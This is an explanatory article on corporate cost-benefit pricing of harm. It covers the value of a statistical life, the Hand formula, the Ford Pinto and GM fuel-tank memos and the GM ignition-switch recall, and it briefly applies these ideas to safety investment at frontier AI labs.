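# How corporate cost-benefit accounting of harm shapes safety investment at frontier AI labs

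## What does it mean for a company to put a price on harm?

Corporate cost-benefit accounting of harm is the practice of comparing what a safety measure would cost a company with the monetary value of the deaths and injuries it would prevent. Every maker of a dangerous product has to decide how safe the product must be, and some have used written calculations to decide. The best record of these calculations comes from the American car industry, because lawsuits, congressional hearings and federal investigations made internal memos public. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the same question.

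A small invented example shows the choice. A carmaker is about to sell a million cars. Its engineers find a weak bracket and expect it to kill three people over the life of the cars. A stronger bracket costs $8 per car, $8 million in all, and would prevent all three deaths. That comes to about $2.7 million per death prevented. A company that prices a death above that sum should fit the bracket, and one that prices it below will leave the bracket out. (Injuries and wrecked cars would count in the bracket's favour too; the example ignores them to keep the arithmetic short.)

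### Three calculations that look alike

So everything hangs on the price, and people who argue about these cases often mix up where it came from.

A regulator deciding whether to require the stronger bracket compares social costs with social benefits, meaning what the bracket and the deaths cost everyone, whoever pays. For the deaths, it uses the value of a statistical life, the sum used in policy analysis for preventing one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, currently sets this value at $14.2 million. Three deaths come to $42.6 million and the brackets cost $8 million, so the regulator should require them.

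The company can do the same calculation with the same social figures, and will get the same answer if its engineers and the regulator agree about the risk. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, Viscusi (2015) urges companies to do this, based on what buyers would want. At $14.2 million per death, removing a three-in-a-million risk of death is worth $42.60 to the average buyer, who would therefore pay $8 more for the car to remove it, but buyers don't know about the bracket.

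The company can instead estimate what it will itself have to pay. Its expected liability is the chance that it will have to pay for a harm, multiplied by the amount it would pay. If all three bereaved families sue and win $1.4 million each, the company pays $4.2 million. If half of such families never connect the crash with the bracket, the expected liability falls to $2.1 million. Either way, the company saves money by leaving the bracket out.

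| Calculation | Price per death | Three deaths | Cost of brackets | Fit the bracket? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, social figures | $14.2 million | $42.6 million | $8 million | Yes |
| Company, same social figures | $14.2 million | $42.6 million | $8 million | Yes |
| Company, own expected liability | $1.4 million, if every family wins | $4.2 million | $8 million | No |

The tenfold gap is invented but plausible. Lost earnings are a main part of what courts award for a death, and Viscusi puts the value of a statistical life at about ten times a worker's lost earnings. He criticizes American carmakers' risk analyses from the 1970s and 1980s for pricing lives at the level of court awards, though it is less clear that Ford's memo on burn deaths did this.

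Expected liability is also only part of a harm's private cost, which is the cost to the company rather than to everyone. Private cost includes fines and lost sales too. Viscusi and the economist Joni Hersch studied 29 product liability lawsuits and found that awards against companies significantly lowered their share prices relative to similar firms. Newspaper reports of pending suits also had some effect. A manager who counts only damages therefore underestimates even the company's own losses.

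### Where the $14.2 million comes from

Economists derive the "value of a statistical life" from what people pay, or accept, for small changes in risk. The name is misleading because no one is valuing a person. In Viscusi's illustration, workers receive an extra $910 a year for a job that carries a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death. Ten thousand such workers together receive an extra $9.1 million a year, and on average one of them dies. The value of a statistical life is then $9.1 million, which was the Department of Transportation's figure for 2012. The figure rose to $14.2 million in 2025 because of adjustments for prices and real incomes.

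*Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, in the magazine *Resources*, traces the federal practice of pricing deaths to Cold War studies of Air Force bombing strategy. Federal economists used to price a death at the earnings it cut off. This method was flawed because it gave no value to people without jobs or to anyone's wish to be safer. In his 1968 essay "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", the economist Thomas Schelling proposed pricing reductions in risk instead. According to Banzhaf (2014), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life*, Schelling hoped this would "dodge the moral thicket" of valuing life, but it made the moral problems more complicated.

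The strongest reply to people who find any such price offensive is that decisions about safety imply a price even when nobody names one. Viscusi borrows an example from Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, of a rule that costs $100 billion and saves ten lives a year for forty years, or $250 million per life. Breyer calculated that someone who favours the rule should also be willing to pay an extra $48,077 for a new car that is 5% safer, which hardly anyone would do.

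The value of a statistical life is neither precise nor permanent. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008) records that the department's first guidance, in January 1993, set it at $2.5 million. At that value, a bracket costing $8 in 1993 money would have narrowly failed the regulator's test. A higher figure may be justified when a defect causes the death, because the defect adds a risk the buyer did not agree to. Viscusi therefore suggests treating the value of a statistical life as a possible floor for penalties in defect cases.

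### The Hand formula and the price of being careless

Courts have their own version of the comparison, and it comes from a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but the bargee, the man in charge of her, had gone ashore the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Was the owner careless to leave her empty? Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, answered with what lawyers now call the Hand formula. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. The precaution is due when

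B < P × L

Judge Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that January days were short, that barges were constantly being moved around the wartime harbour, and that the bargee had been away for 21 hours without an excuse. On those facts, he held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

For the bracket, B is $8 per car and P is three in a million. If L is $14.2 million, P × L is $42.60, which is more than $8, so leaving the bracket out is negligent. If L is $1.4 million, P × L is only $4.20, and leaving it out is not negligent. Hand defined L as the gravity of the injury to the victim. A company that uses its own likely payout instead is measuring its duty of care by its legal exposure, and the formula then lets it skip precautions against any harm it expects to pay little for.

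Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Judges and juries rarely decide it by multiplication. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes courts as also weighing precedent, expert opinion, industry standards and any safety statute the defendant broke. Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the company was careless. Courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and the law on defective products mixes strict rules with negligence-like ones. Suppose the stronger bracket cost $60, which is more than $42.60. Leaving it out would not be negligent, so under a negligence rule the families would get nothing. Under strict liability the company would pay them, but it would still leave the bracket out.

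Leaving out the $8 bracket is negligent if L is the social figure. If the company loses every case, it pays $4.2 million in compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the victims' losses. It has breached its duty of care three times and is still $3.8 million better off. Viscusi explains that, in theory, damages equal to the value of the harm would give the company every reason to prevent it. But damages for a death mostly serve as insurance for the family, and are much lower than what people would pay to avoid the risk.

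Punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter, can close that gap. Economists usually justify them by the chance that a company will escape paying for some of the harm it causes. If victims trace only half of the harm to its cause, each payment has to double for the company to pay for all of it. But the Supreme Court has suggested limits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* it suggested keeping punitive damages below ten times compensation, and in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* it suggested a usual limit of one to one for maritime cases. At one to one in every case, the bracket company would owe $8.4 million in total, barely more than the brackets cost. At nine to one it would owe $42 million, almost the full social cost. A manager who has to choose the bracket years before any trial can't know which ratio will apply, or whether courts will award punitive damages at all.

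### How a car defect becomes a recall

Lawsuits come after an injury, while American vehicle law is supposed to identify problems like the bracket sooner, but it depends heavily on what the manufacturer chooses to report.

Carmakers do not need government approval to sell a car in the United States. They certify that their own vehicles meet minimum standards for such things as brakes, seat belts and fuel systems, which are set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Each year the agency buys a random selection of new vehicles from dealers and pays independent laboratories to test them, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*. A car can pass all of these tests and still have a dangerous part, such as a bracket, if no standard covers that part.

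NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* defines a safety defect, roughly, as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk to safety and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design. This includes steering parts that snap, but not broken radios. The remedy is a recall, in which the maker notifies owners and repairs the defect for free. Makers start most recalls themselves, but when they don't, NHTSA can investigate based on drivers' complaints and other data, ask for a recall, and finally order one. The maker can challenge the order in federal court, where NHTSA has to prove that the defect exists and affects safety.

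Under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the maker must also report a defect within five working days after it "has been determined to be safety related". The report must include a chronology of the events behind that determination, listing warranty claims and field reports with the dates the company received them, so a late report will contain evidence that it was late.

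The weak point is the word "determined". The manufacturer usually makes that determination, and an engineer's worry is not enough to start the reporting period. A company whose committees move slowly, or whose staff classify a problem as something other than safety, can go years without concluding that it owes a report. The fines for violations were small for a large carmaker. In 2014, according to Viscusi, NHTSA could levy at most $7,000 per violation and $35 million for a related series, less than the social cost of the bracket's three deaths.

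Timing also changes the company's calculation. Fitting the stronger bracket in a garage after the cars are sold might cost $60 per car instead of $8, or $60 million if every owner brings the car in. A recall would then fail even the social comparison, because $60 million exceeds $42.6 million. A maker may petition for an exemption from a recall because the defect is inconsequential to safety, but not because the recall is expensive. A company that finds a defect late therefore has a stronger motive to avoid calling it a defect.

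### The same terms at a frontier lab

Van der Merwe and colleagues count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the handful of companies developing frontier AI systems. Safety investment at such a company means the money, staff, computing power and testing time it devotes to reducing harm, and the delays it accepts to do so. Examples include testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release and building safeguards against misuse.

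A carmaker can calculate B, the burden of a precaution, from the prices of parts. A lab's largest burden may be a few weeks' delay while competitors carry on, which has no listed price. The probability of harm, P, and the size of the loss, L, are even harder to estimate. One hypothetical case from van der Merwe and colleagues is a model released without adequate safeguards, which a criminal then uses to write a destructive computer worm. Engineers can use tests and warranty claims to estimate how often a bracket will snap, but no comparable data exist for the worm. Rare catastrophes are harder still to account for, because the loss could exceed everything the company owns.

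### What the records can prove

Outsiders learn what companies calculated mostly from documents written for other purposes, and these differ in what they can prove. A court opinion is good evidence of what the court decided and why, but weaker evidence of what happened, because appeal judges seldom hear witnesses. Hand's account of the sinking opens with "The facts, as the judge found them", and he gave less weight to one of the trial judge's conclusions because no stated facts supported it. When a company appeals against a jury's verdict, the judges generally read the evidence in favour of the side that won, so a damning passage about the company's motives may describe only what the jury was entitled to believe. Admitted statements of fact usually come from a deferred prosecution agreement, in which a charged company admits facts, pays and is monitored, and prosecutors drop the charges if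 it complies. These statements are strong evidence on the points they cover, since the company conceded them against its own interest, but lawyers on both sides negotiated the wording, so an omission proves little. Congressional staff reports are most useful for the internal documents and testimony they reproduce; their conclusions were written by people who work for politicians, and no opposing lawyer has tested them. An inquiry that the company itself commissioned can reach emails and employees that outsiders can't, but the company picked and paid the investigators. One example is GM's 315-page report on its faulty ignition switches. Viscusi found no mention in it of any safety study of the switch and thought the omission significant, though he granted that nobody outside GM knows whether the company did a full cost-benefit analysis in 2007 or only added up the cost of a recall.

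## Did Ford and GM weigh burn deaths against the cost of safer fuel tanks?

In 1973, Ford and GM each put a dollar value on burn deaths in short internal memos that lawyers and journalists later made famous. The Ford memo was not about the Pinto, though it is usually associated with that car, and it is still unclear who at GM read the GM memo.

In the popular story, Ford knew that the fuel tank of its small car, the Pinto, could burst when another car hit it from behind. The story says Ford left out an $11 part that would have fixed the problem because it calculated that paying off the victims would cost less. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), the article that made the car notorious, put the burn deaths at 500 or more. A teaching page from AGSM, an Australian business school, sets out figures from a Ford memo and adds: "On this analysis, Ford decided not to modify the Pinto."

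### Ford's memo, line by line

Grush and Saunby of Ford's safety staff wrote the memo "Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires". Mother Jones (1977) printed the memo's table, which compared the benefits and costs of changing fuel systems at $11 per vehicle.

| Item | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
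| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Cars to change | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks to change | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
| **Total cost** | | | **$137.5 million** |

Grush and Saunby gave the cost as $137 million. Their arithmetic is right, and on these figures the change costs nearly three times as much as its benefits are worth. But deaths make up most of the benefit, so the result depends heavily on the $200,000 value assigned to each one. If the values for burns and vehicles stay the same, the benefits exceed the cost once a death is valued at more than about $690,000. If the value of a burn rises in proportion to the value of a death, the threshold is about $570,000.

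Ford took its $200,000 figure for a death from NHTSA, which had estimated in 1972 what a road death costs society. AGSM's page lists some of the parts, including $900 for the funeral, $3,000 for legal and court expenses and $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering. Most of the total was the victim's lost earnings, which is how the federal government used to value a death. The Department of Transportation's first official value of a statistical life, $2.5 million in 1993, comes to roughly $770,000 in 1973 money. At that value, the benefits of the $11 change would slightly exceed its cost.

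The number of deaths prevented is uncertain too. When NHTSA evaluated the fuel-system standard it had adopted, it put the cost at $9.70 per car, close to Ford's $11. It found that the standard had reduced fires in car crashes but had not affected deaths. *Polishing up the Pinto* (Danley 2005) mentions in a note an earlier evaluation that attributed a 27 percent cut in the death rate to the standard. Both evaluations covered the whole standard, so neither directly tests Ford's estimate of 180 deaths prevented.

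### Why the memo is the wrong document

"The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case", published in 1991 by UCLA law professor Gary Schwartz, is still the standard correction to the popular story. According to a summary on Overlawyered, a blog critical of product lawsuits, Schwartz argued that the memo dealt with American cars in general and with rollovers, and that it did not estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits.

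Readers can check much of this against the table. Its heading names the static rollover test, in which testers turn a car over slowly and measure how much fuel leaks, but the Pinto's reputation came from fires after rear-end collisions. The table also covers 12.5 million vehicles, while the later recall covered only 1.4 million Pintos. The larger figure includes other makers' cars, which a company would have no reason to count if it were forecasting its own legal bills.

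Ford prepared the memo for NHTSA, which was proposing tougher rules on fuel systems. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group critical of Ford, also says Ford used the analysis to oppose the standard. Contrary to the popular story, the 1973 memo can't explain why the Pinto went on sale with a vulnerable tank, because Ford began designing the car in 1968 and was selling it by 1971.

Ford used the regulator's method and its value of $200,000 per life to argue against a regulation. Ford had an obvious interest in the result, and a critic can fairly object that the value was too low. But that objection is about Ford's lobbying, and the memo is not evidence that Ford compared Pinto deaths with Pinto settlements.

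### What Ford knew about the Pinto

Better evidence comes from a lawsuit. In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled in the middle lane of a California freeway. The driver of a Ford Galaxie braked but still hit it at between 28 and 37 miles per hour, and the Pinto burst into flames. Gray died a few days later. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns to his face and entire body. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981), the appeal judge's opinion, gives a detailed history of the car.

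Ford wanted to quickly produce a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The styling came first and determined much of the engineering, including the placement of the fuel tank behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of "crush space" between the axle and the bumper. The differential housing, just ahead of the tank, had a line of exposed bolt heads, and a hard enough blow from behind drove the tank onto them.

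Ford's crash tests revealed the weakness. NHTSA was then proposing that cars should survive a 20-mile-per-hour crash into a fixed barrier, and later a 30-mile-per-hour one, without significant fuel spillage. When a moving barrier struck Pinto prototypes at 21 miles per hour, their tanks punctured and leaked. When a production Pinto hit a fixed barrier at the same speed, the filler neck tore away from the tank and a bolt head punctured the tank. But tanks with rubber bladders held their fuel at 21 miles per hour, a Pinto with two extra structural members passed at 20, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31. Ford could still sell the Pinto despite the failures because the proposed rule was not yet law.

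Tamura also listed what the remedies would have cost. Five of them made up a package:

| Change | Cost per car |
|---|---|
| Lengthwise side members | $2.40 |
| Cross members | $1.80 |
| Rear axle with a smooth housing | $2.10 |
| Stronger bumper | $2.60 |
| Eight more inches of crush space | $6.40 |
| **All five** | **$15.30** |

According to the plaintiffs' evidence, the whole package would have made the tank safe in a collision with a car the size of the Galaxie at 34 to 38 miles per hour. That is at or above almost the whole range of estimates for the crash that killed Gray. Single parts cost less than the package. A shield between the tank and the bolts cost $2.35, a padded "flak suit" $4, and a bladder $5.25 to $8. These figures probably leave out some of what Ford cared about, since adding eight inches to the back of a car whose shape the stylists had already fixed presumably mattered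 more to Ford than the $6.40 expense.

In April 1971 Ford managers met to discuss a financial report by company engineers on the proposed federal standard. The engineers recommended leaving flak suits and bladders off all affected cars until 1976, and estimated that the delay would save $10.9 million in 1974 and 1975. Tamura's long quotation from this report is the closest thing in his opinion to a written calculation about leaving out a safety part. The engineers counted the money saved but did not count deaths. They also thought further crash tests might show that the parts were unnecessary.

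The clearest testimony about motive came from Harley Copp, a former executive who had run Ford's crash tests. He testified that Ford's highest management knew the tank could rupture at low speed and that the fixes were cheap, but went ahead because omitting or delaying them saved money. He recalled two senior engineers complaining that management would not change the design if the change cost anything. Copp was hardly a neutral witness, since Ford had dismissed him and he later told Schwartz that he had been a major source for the Mother Jones article. But his successor as head of crash testing admitted that the results had gone up the chain of command, which supports the part of Copp's testimony about what managers knew.

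Tamura was deciding only whether a jury could reasonably have found malice, which in California included conscious disregard of public safety, so he resolved every conflict in the evidence against Ford. The test results and the April 1971 report are still strong evidence because Ford produced them. The price list and the motive are weaker, and Tamura conceded that much of the evidence was circumstantial. Schwartz disputed some of the details. Danley, citing Schwartz's article, reports that witnesses disagreed about whether a bladder was feasible and that no carmaker had ever used a tank within a tank, another of the proposed fixes. Tamura had also called the Pinto's bumper weaker than that of any other American car, but a prosecution witness at Ford's later criminal trial thought it was about the same as three rivals' bumpers and said that "they were all bad".

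The count of 500 deaths was badly wrong. Federal investigators had found 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires by 1977. A columnist at WardsAuto, a trade publication, published a correction about "exploding Pintos" after a Ford manager pointed him to Schwartz. According to Schwartz's comparisons, as given in Danley's notes, Pintos had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million cars a year, against 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. Their overall death rate was 8.7 percent below the subcompact average in 1975 and 4.7 percent below it in 1976. Some rivals did much worse, and Danley wonders why Volkswagen did not get similar press coverage.

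Most of these figures don't isolate the tank defect at issue in the lawsuit, because they also count deaths from other causes. A Ford analysis limited to fatal rear-end fires gave the Pinto a rate of 2.74 against 2.24 for comparable cars, about 22 percent higher. Even that comparison is imprecise, because the Volkswagen Beetle, with its rear engine and differently placed tank, lowered the average for the other cars, while later Pintos with safer tanks lowered the Pinto's. The Pinto was probably ordinary in overall safety but somewhat worse than its rivals in rear-end fires.

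### What the Pinto cost Ford

The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, 44 times his compensation. The trial judge told him to accept $3.5 million or face a new trial, and the appeal court upheld the reduced sum. (Tamura wrote that $3.5 million was about 0.005 percent of Ford's net worth and 0.03 percent of its 1976 income. On the figures he gives, $7.7 billion and $983 million, it was about 0.045 percent and 0.36 percent. His point survives the correction.)

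Including compensation for Grimshaw and the Gray family, Ford owed about $6.6 million, well below the $10.9 million its engineers had expected to save by waiting. That was the cost of only one lawsuit, but it illustrates why Tamura allowed punitive damages in such cases: a manufacturer may find it more profitable to pay compensation than to fix a defect. Regulation added little pressure, since the largest federal penalty for breaking safety standards was then $800,000 for a related series of violations.

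Ford recalled the cars in June 1978, ten months after NHTSA opened an investigation and just before *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on car safety. Ford agreed to fit a longer filler pipe and a plastic shield to keep the bolts away from the tank. The Center for Auto Safety notes that NHTSA had made an initial finding of a defect even though the cars met the federal fuel-system standard.

That summer three teenage girls burned to death in a Pinto in Indiana, and prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide. Ford got the trial moved about fifty miles to the town of Winamac because of local prejudice, as the law professor Richard Epstein described at the time. In 1980 the jury acquitted the company. The verdict is weak evidence about the tank, because the case was largely about how Ford had handled the recall. Ford's lead lawyer also defended the tank's design, for fear that jurors would judge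 it anyway.

### GM's $2.40 a car

GM's memo looks much more like the document in the Pinto story. On June 29, 1973 Edward Ivey, an engineer in GM's Oldsmobile division, wrote two pages entitled "Value Analysis of Auto Fuel Fed Fire Related Fatalities". Multinational Monitor's *Judge to GM* (1998), a column hostile to GM, gives the arithmetic:

500 deaths × $200,000 ÷ 41 million cars = $2.44 per car

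Ivey rounded this to $2.40 and wrote that the deaths were costing GM that much for each car in operation. *General Motors Corp. v. McGee* (Gross, 2002), a Florida appeal opinion about a different GM fire, quotes more of the memo. Ivey estimated that preventing fuel-fed fires in all accidents would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He cautioned that nobody could really put a price on a life, and that no design could prevent every fire unless the fuel itself did not burn.

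The $2.40 is a cost per car per year, because Ivey's 500 was a maximum for deaths in one year and 41 million was the number of GM vehicles on the road. Over ten years, the cost would be about $24 per car. If Ivey meant the $2.20 as a limit on what to spend when building a car, it looks roughly ten times too low, even at $200,000 per death.

It is also unclear whose cost Ivey was counting. The phrase "costing General Motors" suggests expected liability. But Ronald Elwell, for years GM's in-house specialist on car fires, testified that Ivey had told him the $200,000 came from an insurance council and represented society's loss of the victim's income. If so, Ivey valued each death by its cost to society but described the result as a cost to GM. The quoted passages don't estimate how many victims would sue GM or how much they would win.

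### Who asked for the memo, and who read it?

GM said that Ivey, a very junior engineer, wrote the memo on his own initiative and that no manager saw it or used it. Elwell testified that a copy reached his desk in 1980 or 1981 in a plain brown wrapper, with a cover page listing Oldsmobile managers as recipients. He said Ivey told him the next year that a supervisor had assigned the work. The colleague Elwell named as the sender denied sending the copy, and the safety engineer in whose desk it had supposedly been found said he had never seen it. Ivey testified that he had never met Elwell and did not know why he had written the memo.

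In November 1981 a GM lawyer interviewed Ivey. According to the lawyer's notes, known in court as Document 210, Ivey said the analysis was meant to help Oldsmobile managers who were "trying to figure out how much Olds could spend on fuel systems". GM employees had given him the information, and the finished memo had gone to management. Mother Jones' *Side-Saddle Madness* (1998) quotes another GM lawyer's note that Ivey "did not do it on his own". Yet between 1984 and 1991 Ivey testified repeatedly that he could not remember why he wrote the memo.

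The notes came to light through a lawsuit by the McGee family, whose Oldsmobile station wagon caught fire in 1991 after a runaway trailer punctured its tank. Their 13-year-old son died. When the family's lawyers asked for documents relating to the memo, GM said there were none, but the lawyers found several on a list GM had filed in another case. The appeal court agreed with GM that lawyers' interview notes are normally confidential, but held that GM had lost that protection by failing to disclose that the documents existed.

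Document 210 is strong evidence on the narrow point, because a lawyer working for GM had no obvious reason to invent an answer that hurt his client, and he wrote it down sixteen years before the McGee trial. It is much weaker evidence that anyone designed a fuel tank around the $2.40 figure. Elwell testified that an engineer had told him a $4.50 shield was too expensive, and that GM's chairman, Roger Smith, wanted not "one penny more" spent on safety than federal standards required. The engineers GM called as witnesses denied that management had capped their spending and gave technical reasons for leaving shields out, including a test in which a tank inside a plastic shield folded and leaked. The jury saw Document 210 and heard both sides over several months. It found GM liable and awarded the McGees $60 million in compensation, but refused to award punitive damages.

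### The Malibu verdict

A Los Angeles jury that saw the memo a year later was far harsher. On Christmas Eve 1993, a drunk driver had run into the back of Patricia Anderson's 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The two adults got out, but Anderson's four children were trapped in the burning car. All six survived, with severe burns. The tank was 11 inches from the rear of the car, according to FindLaw's *Gas Tank Fires*. World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet, reported that jurors heard evidence that GM had declined to spend $8.59 per car on moving the tank because settling lawsuits cost less. The lawsuit figure in that comparison was Ivey's $2.40.

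In July 1999 the jury awarded $107 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, the largest award in an American injury case up to then. The Seattle Times' *$4.9 Billion Awarded In Exploding Gas Tank Case* (1999) quoted law professor Gregory Keating as saying that awards of that size give the tort system "something of a lottery character". The trial judge soon cut the punitive damages to $1.09 billion, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Fix car design before lawsuit* reported. That was still about ten times the compensation. GM appealed, then settled on undisclosed terms. Overlawyered, which recorded the settlement, objected that federal statistics showed the Malibu had a safety record well above average.

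The comparison the jurors heard is shaky because it sets the price of a part that lasts as long as the car against a single year's deaths. Correcting it does not help GM. Even at $200,000 per death, fire deaths would cost about $24 per car over ten years, so moving the tank would pay for itself if it prevented a little more than a third of them. Only experiments on mock jurors can begin to show whether the memo itself angered the jurors or whether they would have punished GM as heavily without it.

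### A decision or a routine?

The sociologists Matthew Lee and David Ermann argue in "Pinto 'Madness' as a Flawed Landmark Narrative" (1999) that no one at Ford consciously chose to market an unsafe car, though most people who write about the Ford and GM cases assume that somebody decided to let customers burn. In their account, engineers in separate departments followed the accepted practice of their company and industry, where people expected small cars to fare badly in crashes. Rear-impact tests were new, and people at Ford did not treat a failed one as a reason to stop production.

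Dennis Gioia, Ford's recall coordinator in the early 1970s and later a professor of management, gave an inside account of how Ford handled reports of Pinto fires. The New Yorker's *The engineer's lament* describes how a field report first brought the Pinto to his attention in 1973. In a 1992 article, "Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics", Gioia explained that he sorted such reports by habit, looking for failures that happened often or had an obvious cause. A handful of burned Pintos did not seem to qualify, and he and his colleagues voted against a recall. He drove a Pinto himself. Gioia was explaining his own conduct from memory nearly two decades later, which is a reason for some caution, but he did not excuse himself. He blamed the mental routines that had kept him from seeing an ethical problem.

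Routine explains what happened in Gioia's office better than what happened at the April 1971 meeting, where managers had a named safety part, its price and a recommendation to wait. Tamura wrote that Ford had been "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits", and the managers did choose the profits. But the report he quoted put no value on lives. The report was about how cheaply Ford could meet a federal rule and how long it could delay the spending. Its figures did not count drivers burned before the rule took effect. If Elwell was right about Roger Smith's instruction, GM's engineers worked in much the same way.

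Danley asks how far a legal judgment can settle who deserves moral blame, and the law in these cases was inconsistent about weighing deaths against costs. Two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, California's highest court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* that jurors could judge a design by comparing its dangers with its benefits. Schwartz pointed out that this encourages manufacturers to make the same comparison, but he thought many would hesitate because juries find it unconscionable.

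For the Pinto, an honest comparison would probably have favored at least one of the fixes, even at the notorious memo's low value of $200,000 per death. Fitting the $15.30 package to the 1.4 million cars that Ford later recalled would have cost $21.4 million, or about $790,000 for each of the 27 known deaths, so Ford would have turned it down. Fitting the $2.35 shield at the factory would have cost $3.3 million, which would have been justified if it prevented 17 of the 27 deaths. Ford had to add a shield years later, in the recall. Ford's engineers could not have known the number of deaths in 1971, and $2.35 is the plaintiffs' figure.

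## Why did GM leave a dangerous ignition switch in its cars for a decade?

By 2005 GM knew that the ignition switch in several of its small cars could slip out of position and stop the engine while the car was moving, but it did not recall the cars until 2014. GM engineers considered and rejected several repairs, some costing less than a dollar per car. They had classed the fault as an inconvenience to customers, so they did not put a price on deaths the way Edward Ivey had in 1973.

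GM admitted most of this account in September 2015, when it signed a deferred prosecution agreement with a long statement of facts, which prosecutors filed with the *Verified Complaint* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2015).

### How a knee could disable an airbag

A spring-loaded plunger inside the switch held the key in the "Run" position. GM's specification, finalized by March 2001, required at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque to move the key from "Run" to "Accessory". That is roughly the twist of a 300-gram weight hanging from a five-centimetre lever. The switch GM used needed less torque than that, so a heavy key ring, a pothole or the driver's knee could turn the key out of "Run".

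When the weak switch let the key slip, the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes, which made a crash more likely. The airbag control module also lost power, so the front airbags might not inflate in a crash.

GM put the switch in the Saturn Ion, which went on sale in 2002, then in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several less popular models. In July 2004 a 37-year-old mother died in an Ion whose airbags did not deploy, and an Ion passenger died in a similar crash that November. In July 2005 a 16-year-old girl died in a Cobalt in Maryland. The car's data showed that the ignition had been in "Accessory". Some GM employees had understood by 2001 that switching off the ignition would disable the airbags, but the engineers who handled the stalling complaints did not realize this.

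### No "acceptable business case"

The supplier, Delphi, tested early versions of the switch in 2001 and early 2002 and repeatedly marked the torque "Not OK". It also warned GM that a stronger mechanism could strain other parts of the switch, delay production and raise costs. The GM engineer in charge, Ray DeGiorgio, had already had to redesign the switch's electrical system, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). He told Delphi to "maintain present course" and signed one email "Ray (tired of the switch from hell) DeGiorgio".

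Complaints began almost immediately. In June 2003 the owner of an Ion with 3,474 miles on it reported having "bumped the key and the car shut off". GM opened an engineering inquiry in November 2004. Its engineers considered strengthening the switch. They also considered replacing the key's long slot for the key ring with a small hole, so that the ring could not slide to one side and pull on the key with as much leverage.

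GM's engineers closed their inquiry into the switch in March 2005 without changing anything, because no proposal represented "an acceptable business case". They thought each fix would take too long, cost too much and still not rule out accidental shutoffs. A quality manager opened a second inquiry in May, noting that GM was having to buy back Cobalts from customers. This time the engineers agreed to change the key for the 2007 model, then dropped the idea.

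The fixes would have cost GM little. At a hearing in April 2014, Representative Diana DeGette put a GM document into the record and said it showed that the "unacceptable" cost increase was 57 cents (hearing transcript, House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2015). Internal GM documents from 2005 give a higher estimate of 90 cents for each stronger switch, plus $400,000 for tooling. GM admitted to prosecutors that the new key would have cost less than a dollar per car and significantly reduced the shutoffs.

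One engineer, the Cobalt's vehicle performance manager, argued that suddenly losing power steering and power brakes was a potential safety problem and that GM should fix it regardless of cost, but he lost the argument. He was not thinking of the airbags at the time.

GM chose to advise drivers to carry fewer keys. In February 2005 it sent dealers a notice about the stalls, telling them to suggest that customers remove "unessential items from their key chain" (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). In June, after journalists had experienced shutoffs, two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily turn the key. GM then told a newspaper that it did not consider this a safety issue, a statement that a columnist at the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* found funny.

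In December GM sent dealers a formal bulletin offering an insert that turned the slot in the key into a hole. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reported that the draft had used the word "stall" but the final version did not. GM later admitted that a senior manager, one of the two executives who had driven the Cobalt in June, had removed the word to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. Avoiding such words was a wider practice at GM. A dealer who searched the bulletins for "stall" would not have found this one, and over nine years only about 430 customers received the insert.

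### The same part number

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a switch with a longer plunger for new cars. Fortune (2014) reported that the change cost nothing and used a part that had been available in 2001. If so, the cost objections of 2005 were weaker than they seemed.

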